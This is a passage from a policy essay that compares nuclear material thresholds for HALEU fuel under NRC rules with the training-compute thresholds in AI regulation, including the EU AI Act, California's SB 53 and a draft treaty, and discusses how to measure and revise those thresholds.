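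The NRC has filled the gap one license at a time. Its information sheet *Fuel Cycle* says that a site may need supplemental measures because threats have changed and the agency understands the risks better. Staff decide which measures to require, based partly on how attractive the material is to a thief, and write them into the license. The measures can include background checks, searches at entrances and exits, alarm stations, patrols, and arrangements with local police. The details are secret, so outsiders can't compare one plant with another.

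The most important change is in timing. The 1979 rules call for "early" detection of an intruder in the area where the material is. The supplemental measures aim at "prompt" detection of an attempt to remove the material. The stricter Category I rules require the site to prevent the theft.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to put the stricter standard into its general rules. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would require prompt detection at fixed sites with Category II material. Licensees would also have to delay a bulk theft, analyze the conditions at their own site, and have more than one layer of defense. The notice cites HALEU for new reactors as an example of what the changes are meant to support. The proposal would not raise HALEU to Category I. Licensees that already hold Category II material would not have to change anything, because in the NRC's view their approved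 plans already meet the new objectives.

This provision is a small and atypical part of a very large proposal. The NRC (2026) presented the proposal as a way to reduce unnecessary burdens, in line with an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025. The agency expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. The proposal would, for instance, drop the requirement for at least ten armed responders at a nuclear power plant and let some plants rely on the police.

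Lyman's organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked the rule for these reasons. But its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the HALEU provision a "bright spot" and said the rule recognized HALEU as more dangerous than people had assumed. Because the group opposed the rest of the rule, its praise is decent evidence that the provision is an improvement.

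Comments closed on July 27, 2026. The NRC had apparently not finished the rule by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order. HALEU plants still operate under the 1979 rules and whatever the NRC has added to each license.

### Lyman's threshold and the declassified cable

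In 2025 Lyman supplied the number that the *Science* article had left out, proposing that HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 should have protection similar to Category I. His analysis uses published information and computer codes. He acknowledges that reports from US national laboratories call the direct use of HALEU in weapons "impractical but not impossible", and that a weapon made from it would probably be less efficient than one made from HEU.

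His proposal restores something that American policy lost after 1954, a threshold that depends on both the enrichment and the amount. The various rules and proposals are easiest to compare as amounts of 19.75 percent uranium:

| Rule or proposal | Uranium-235 | Total uranium at 19.75 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The 1954 memorandum's cap on one country's holdings | About 6 kg | About 31 kg |
| Start of NRC Category II | 10 kg | 51 kg |
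| Lyman's proposed start of Category I protection | About 20 kg | About 101 kg |
| One SQ, if the IAEA classed HALEU as direct-use | 25 kg | 127 kg |
| One SQ under the IAEA's present rules | 75 kg | 380 kg |

Lyman's figure is more than three times the 1954 cap. It is four times the 5 kg of uranium-235 at which Category I begins for HEU, so he does treat HALEU as less dangerous than HEU. But almost any power reactor that uses HALEU would exceed his threshold with its first load of fuel. The proposal would therefore put most of the new industry in Category I, but would not affect research reactors with small stocks.

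He made a historical argument that November in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, after the release of the 1977 State Department cable that put the line for direct weapon use at 10 percent. The article's opening, reprinted in CND Salisbury's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025), calls the cable "an important piece of the puzzle" of how the IAEA's system began. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) went further in its summary of the article and said the cable showed an urgent need for an international review of reactors that use HALEU.

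The cable is good evidence that experts had not always agreed on 20 percent, but it adds little technical evidence because no formal study lay behind it. A review still seems justified, and the better reason for one is that reactors may soon hold tonnes of material whose danger the public experts can't agree on.

### Money spent under the line

Since 2018 governments and companies have invested heavily on the assumption that 19.75 percent fuel is LEU. In 2020 Congress directed the Energy Department to share HALEU with private companies, and the department offered up to $4 billion toward two demonstration reactors that would each need tonnes of the fuel. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added $700 million for civilian HALEU supplies. Congress later provided another $2.72 billion to subsidize LEU production, including HALEU. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, noted in August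 2026 that federal laws direct the department to support HALEU and advanced reactors. The department therefore could not simply drop the fuel if its officials came to doubt it.

Physical commitments to HALEU have followed. In July 2026 the government made its third round of HALEU allocations. The conditional awards went to a planned nuclear-powered NASA mission to Mars and a microreactor for the Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). PolicyRisk's *NRC Greenlights TRISO-X's HALEU Nuclear Fuel Factory in Oak Ridge* (2026) reports that TRISO-X received a license in February for a HALEU fuel factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC's staff had recommended a 40-year term, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Approves New Nuclear Fuel Plant in Oak Ridge, TN* (2026). A license of that length would last until 2066.

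All this makes the line harder to move, even though the uranium is as dangerous as it was in 2018. A designer who chooses 19.75 percent also settles the size of the core, how long the fuel will last, and which tests the fuel has to pass. Lowering the enrichment later means redoing much of that work, or abandoning the design if it can't run on weaker fuel. By then, suppliers have also equipped their plants for the original fuel, and customers have ordered reactors that depend on it. A 12 percent limit in 2018 would have disappointed some engineers whose designs were still on paper, but a few years from now it could leave finished factories without a use.

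The people a lower limit would hurt are also easy to identify, and they have a lobbying organization. The benefit would be a smaller chance of a catastrophe that may never happen, and the best evidence about the size of that benefit is classified. Officials who have spent billions on HALEU would have to admit that they had checked its security risks too late. Kemp and colleagues raised a similar concern for the industry, calling the review urgent because companies need to know about any security problem with the fuel before they build reactors around it.

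After a plant is built, tightening its security is easier than lowering the enrichment of its fuel. The operator can add guards, alarms and searches, but a fast reactor built for 18.5 percent fuel can't switch to 12 percent. The NRC took the easier course in 2026, when it proposed better protection for new licensees' sites and left the enrichment of their fuel alone. Even so, stricter security is cheaper to impose before construction, because walls, entrances and storage areas are more expensive to change later.

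## 2023 to 2026: fixed thresholds for AI and the nuclear comparison

Since 2023, governments have also been writing fixed numbers into rules for artificial intelligence. Most of these rules are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training means running huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation (FLOP). The thresholds in law are mostly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

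Regulators settled on compute as a proxy for hazard, like the SQ, because bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models and a developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that regulating capabilities and risks would be more direct, but that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

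| Threshold | Source | What happens above it | Who can change it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023 | Reports to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Public safety documents and incident reports | State legislature | In effect since January |
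| 10^24 | Draft treaty of November 2025 | Ban on training | The United States and China together | Proposal only |
| 10^22 | The same draft | Advance approval and monitoring | The United States and China together | Proposal only |

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". A model poses such a risk if it has "high impact capabilities". These are hard to measure, so under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

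The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put the threshold at about half the compute of one of the best models of the time. The Commission's document does not identify any danger that begins at 10^25 FLOP.

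A company whose model is above the line can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the line as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

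Companies with models in this class have to notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and guard against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). EU lawmakers amended the Act that year and postponed many of its other rules, but they kept the numerical threshold and, as the National Law Review notes, the timetable for general-purpose models. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

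### The American 10^26

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a threshold ten times higher. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order did not explain the number. No publicly known model had reached it, so in practice it applied to the next generation of models. A second threshold, at 10^23, covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because officials thought such a model could be dangerous with much less training computation. The Secretary of Commerce could revise both numbers but had not done so when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

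*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) compared the European and American lines by cost. Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies, including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it expected. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he had a commercial interest in the subject, but he seems to have been right, at least about systems. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

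State law still uses the 10^26 figure. California's governor vetoed one bill that used it, SB 1047, in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires developers of models above the line to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the number. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

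### A treaty with lower limits

The lowest thresholds come from people who want to stop AI development instead of supervising it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current methods would likely lead to human extinction.

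Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. It is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. They chose 10^22 partly for convenience. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 H100s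 outside monitored sites.

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

Others have proposed very different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for international agreements. Some of the spread is because the proposals attach different rules to their numbers, but the highest is ten thousand times the lowest, which suggests that nobody knows even roughly how much compute is dangerous. By comparison, the long dispute over the plutonium SQ has been about whether 8 kg should be 4 kg or 1 kg.

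### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model.

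A capability threshold is closer to the danger than a count of operations, but it's still a proxy, because harm also depends on who uses the model, what materials they can obtain, and whether somebody stops them. "Meaningful help" is also hard to measure. Testers give the model questions and tasks, then have to judge how much its answers would help a real person who intends harm.

Scholefield and colleagues describe this kind of testing as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can significantly change the result. They also cite the researcher Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon.

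OpenAI faced this uncertainty when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The IAEA's "cannot be excluded" standard for the SQ is similar. Both thresholds depend on how confident the assessor can be, as well as on the hazard.

The main difference is who controls the threshold. OpenAI wrote its own threshold, can rewrite it, and decides when a model has reached it, while a nuclear plant operator has no such power over an SQ.

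### Who compares AI with uranium

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used the nuclear record to assess whether countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, and studied nonproliferation agreements, American-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. He concluded that, with substantial preparation, checking large-scale AI training would involve only difficulties that nuclear arms control had managed. His findings support qualified optimism about inspection, but not any particular limit.

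In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the nuclear comparison to argue for controlling the physical input to AI. They liken making chips to mining uranium, and using the chips to train a model to enriching it. Each step is slow, expensive and possible to monitor. They think AI may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. They also list several ways the analogy fails.

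Belfield, in a paper written in September 2024 and published in 2025, proposed institutions modeled on the nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate their AI companies, as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the counterpart of the NPT, countries without approved regulation could not import the most advanced chips. He assumes that AI progress will continue to depend heavily on compute, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread training across many sites.

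An institution similar to the first now has diplomatic support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that Finland and Norway were leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries had signed it and the EU backed it, but the United States opposed international regulation of AI.

Scher and colleagues cite arms control to justify their use of fixed numbers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that a numerical cap prevents disputes over how to interpret vaguer language.

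Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a more modest case for thresholds. In a 2024 paper that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, they describe training compute as an "initial filter" that identifies models deserving a closer look. This use is easier to defend because the filter only has to avoid missing too many dangerous models, without determining which models are dangerous.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute can do even this reliably. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk. Small models often outperform older, much larger ones. A developer can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more compute on each question,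 and neither necessarily counts toward the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe the "scaling laws" linking compute to capability as empirical observations, not scientific laws.

Her objections are strongest against a rule that treats every model below the line as safe. They are weaker against Heim and Koessler's filter, as long as regulators have another way to find the dangerous models it misses.

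### Can anyone count it?

From here on, the comparisons with the SQ and the 20 percent line are inferences from the nuclear record, except where a named author makes them.

Inspectors can check a nuclear plant's records because the uranium or plutonium is still there to measure. Training compute is the amount of computation already done, so none of it is left to measure when the run ends. The developer has a file of weights, but its size does not show how long the training lasted.

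Outsiders can estimate the compute if the developer publishes enough about the run. A common approximation for language models is:

compute = 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure Scher and colleagues use. If DeepSeek had kept the number of tokens secret, nobody outside the company could have done this calculation.

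Sastry and colleagues say that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. This is fair for the capacity of a known set of chips, but much less so for a finished model's training history. The rules also differ on what to count. California includes later fine-tuning in the total, while the draft treaty has a separate limit for further training of older models. The draft also has to specify how to count less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster.

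Chips are a better counterpart to nuclear material, because inspectors can count them and give them serial numbers. Baker compares accounting for uranium with accounting for advanced chips. But Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time available gives an upper limit on the compute a developer used.

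The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production but could still measure its declared enriched uranium until June 2025. If inspectors lost track of a country's chips, they would have no similar product to measure. Baker adds that centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

### Better algorithms

The physical properties of uranium-235 have not changed since 1954. The amount of material needed for a weapon also depends on the builder's skill, but even the critics' lowest value for plutonium was an eighth of the IAEA's. Better algorithms may cut the compute needed for a given AI capability by the same factor in a few years, which would change the level of capability that a fixed compute threshold represents.

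Suppose that improvements halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. The halving rate is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Effective compute, measured by what the same capability would have cost at the start, is then:

effective compute = actual compute × 2^(number of years)

After three years, a developer can get eight times as much out of the same number of operations. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP set at the end of 2023, a developer could by the end of 2026 train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the limit was set. To keep covering models with the original capability, regulators would have had to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

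The assumed rate is slower than the usual estimate. Scher and colleagues say that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make the effective limit 27 times as high after three years. Their source is a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months but could not rule out anything from five to fourteen months. Over three years, that uncertainty makes a large difference:

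| Time for the required compute to halve | Effective limit after three years, starting at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 × 10^25 |
| 12 months (the assumption above) | 8 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 5 months | 1.5 × 10^27 |

If the eight-month estimate is right, a model just under the European threshold today could be as capable as one that would have been well over the American threshold in 2023.

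Progress is also uneven. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of average progress, so a regulator who lowered the limit by a third every few months would still have been too late.

Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting research into better algorithms and allowing only approved techniques in monitored training runs. They dislike the idea but think the limit would fail without it. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and monitoring those would be unacceptable even if it were possible. Like the 2015 Iran agreement, their draft combines several limits, but its ban on certain research goes much further than the agreement's limits on uranium and centrifuges.

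### Should the number go up or down?

The largest training runs are also growing, which would justify moving the threshold the other way. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would be possible by 2030. If growth were steady, the largest run would become almost four times bigger every year and reach around 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, a hundred times the European threshold.

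So the 10^25 threshold is becoming too low to single out the leading models and too high to catch every model with the capabilities that worried people in 2023. Whether a regulator should raise or lower it depends on what the threshold is for. Belfield writes that governments intend compute thresholds to rise so that they affect only a few leading systems. Baker suggests that a threshold should ideally keep covering high-risk development even as better algorithms reduce the compute required, which would usually mean lowering the threshold.

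The AI Act does not settle whether the threshold should single out the most advanced models or catch a fixed level of danger. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. A higher state of the art is a reason to raise the threshold under the first aim, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it under the second. The Commission has said it wants to single out the most advanced models, which suggests an increase. That would exempt models more capable than those the EU first had in mind.

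Nuclear regulators have had an easier problem. Nobody wants to raise the plutonium SQ because the world now has more plutonium.

### Copies

A stocktaking may reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the material is gone from the plant. The same kind of check would not reveal the theft of an AI model, even if inspectors did it every day, because the thief copies a file and leaves the original in place.

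A training compute threshold also fails to account for copying, because it applies to the company that trained the model, but others can use the model once they have a copy. Sastry and colleagues consider copying a significant limitation of the nuclear analogy. They argue that publishing scientific information about nuclear weapons has not seriously undermined nonproliferation, because a country still needs the material. But once a model's weights are published, a person with moderate expertise can use the model without paying for the training, and running a model takes far less compute than training it.

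By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and the developers of many had released the weights. The draft treaty is therefore meant to stop only large-scale retraining of these models, not their use, which is why it sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

The EU has dealt with one related problem. A company can turn a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, which might fall below a threshold if regulators looked only at the smaller version. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Technology's Legal Edge describes them, the smaller version still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did. This rule works when regulators know where a model came from, but an anonymous copy on somebody else's server is much harder to trace.

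The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful before a training run ends. After that, preventing theft matters more than counting, and the closer parallel is the physical protection of nuclear material. In 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company had security likely to stop criminal hacking groups or its own dishonest employees.

### A reason to look, or a certificate of safety?

People often misread the SQ as the minimum for a bomb. After the 20 percent line lost its mass cap, it gave the impression that uranium below it was harmless in any amount. People could similarly misread a compute threshold as the minimum for a dangerous AI model and assume that any model below it is harmless.

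As written, the existing AI rules mostly avoid this mistake. In Europe, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a company can rebut, and the Commission can also apply the rules to models below that threshold. The Commission also calls training compute an imperfect proxy in its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. The American order required companies to report but did not forbid them to train anything. These rules use compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend.

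In practice, the threshold may matter more than the exceptions, because a company above it has duties automatically, while one below it has them only if the Commission makes a case. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, another near-frontier model of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the European threshold. The duties would apply to such a model only if officials had the time and evidence to designate it.

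The draft treaty, by contrast, bans training above 10^24 FLOP unless the coalition grants an exception, and requires no oversight below 10^22. Scher and colleagues say models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, and that the coalition should watch for changes. But the lower threshold would lead people to think that any training run below it was safe enough to ignore. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialized models may have dangerous capabilities despite using little compute. The 2023 American order partly allowed for this by setting a lower threshold for biological models.

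A threshold also affects what companies build. Designers of new reactors choose fuel enriched to 19.75 percent because the rules change at 20 percent. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, urges lawmakers to consider how a rule based on FLOP may influence AI development. A developer could stay under 10^25 FLOP by using better data or having the model do more work after training, which would make the model cheaper but not necessarily safer.

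### Changing the number

AI rules have one advantage over the SQs, because most of their drafters expected the numbers to go out of date. The SQs began as provisional guidelines, but their values have never changed. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold, which it can do by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

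But the power to revise a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revision as often as "every couple of months", according to Scholefield and colleagues. The European threshold has stayed the same since negotiators agreed on it in 2023. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He saw a conflict between keeping the law current and keeping it predictable for companies. A company that has planned a model around one threshold will not want it lowered halfway through training.

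Baker found that states adopted changes to nuclear inspections much more quickly when a majority vote was enough than when national legislatures had to ratify them. This suggests that the Commission's power is better for making changes quickly than California's arrangement, where the legislature has to pass a new law.

The draft treaty has the fastest procedure for changing a threshold. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body could make the change immediately. But the change would expire after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Either could restore the old limit by withholding approval, and that limit would become weaker every year as algorithms improved. None of the rules discussed here automatically lowers its threshold on a fixed schedule to compensate.
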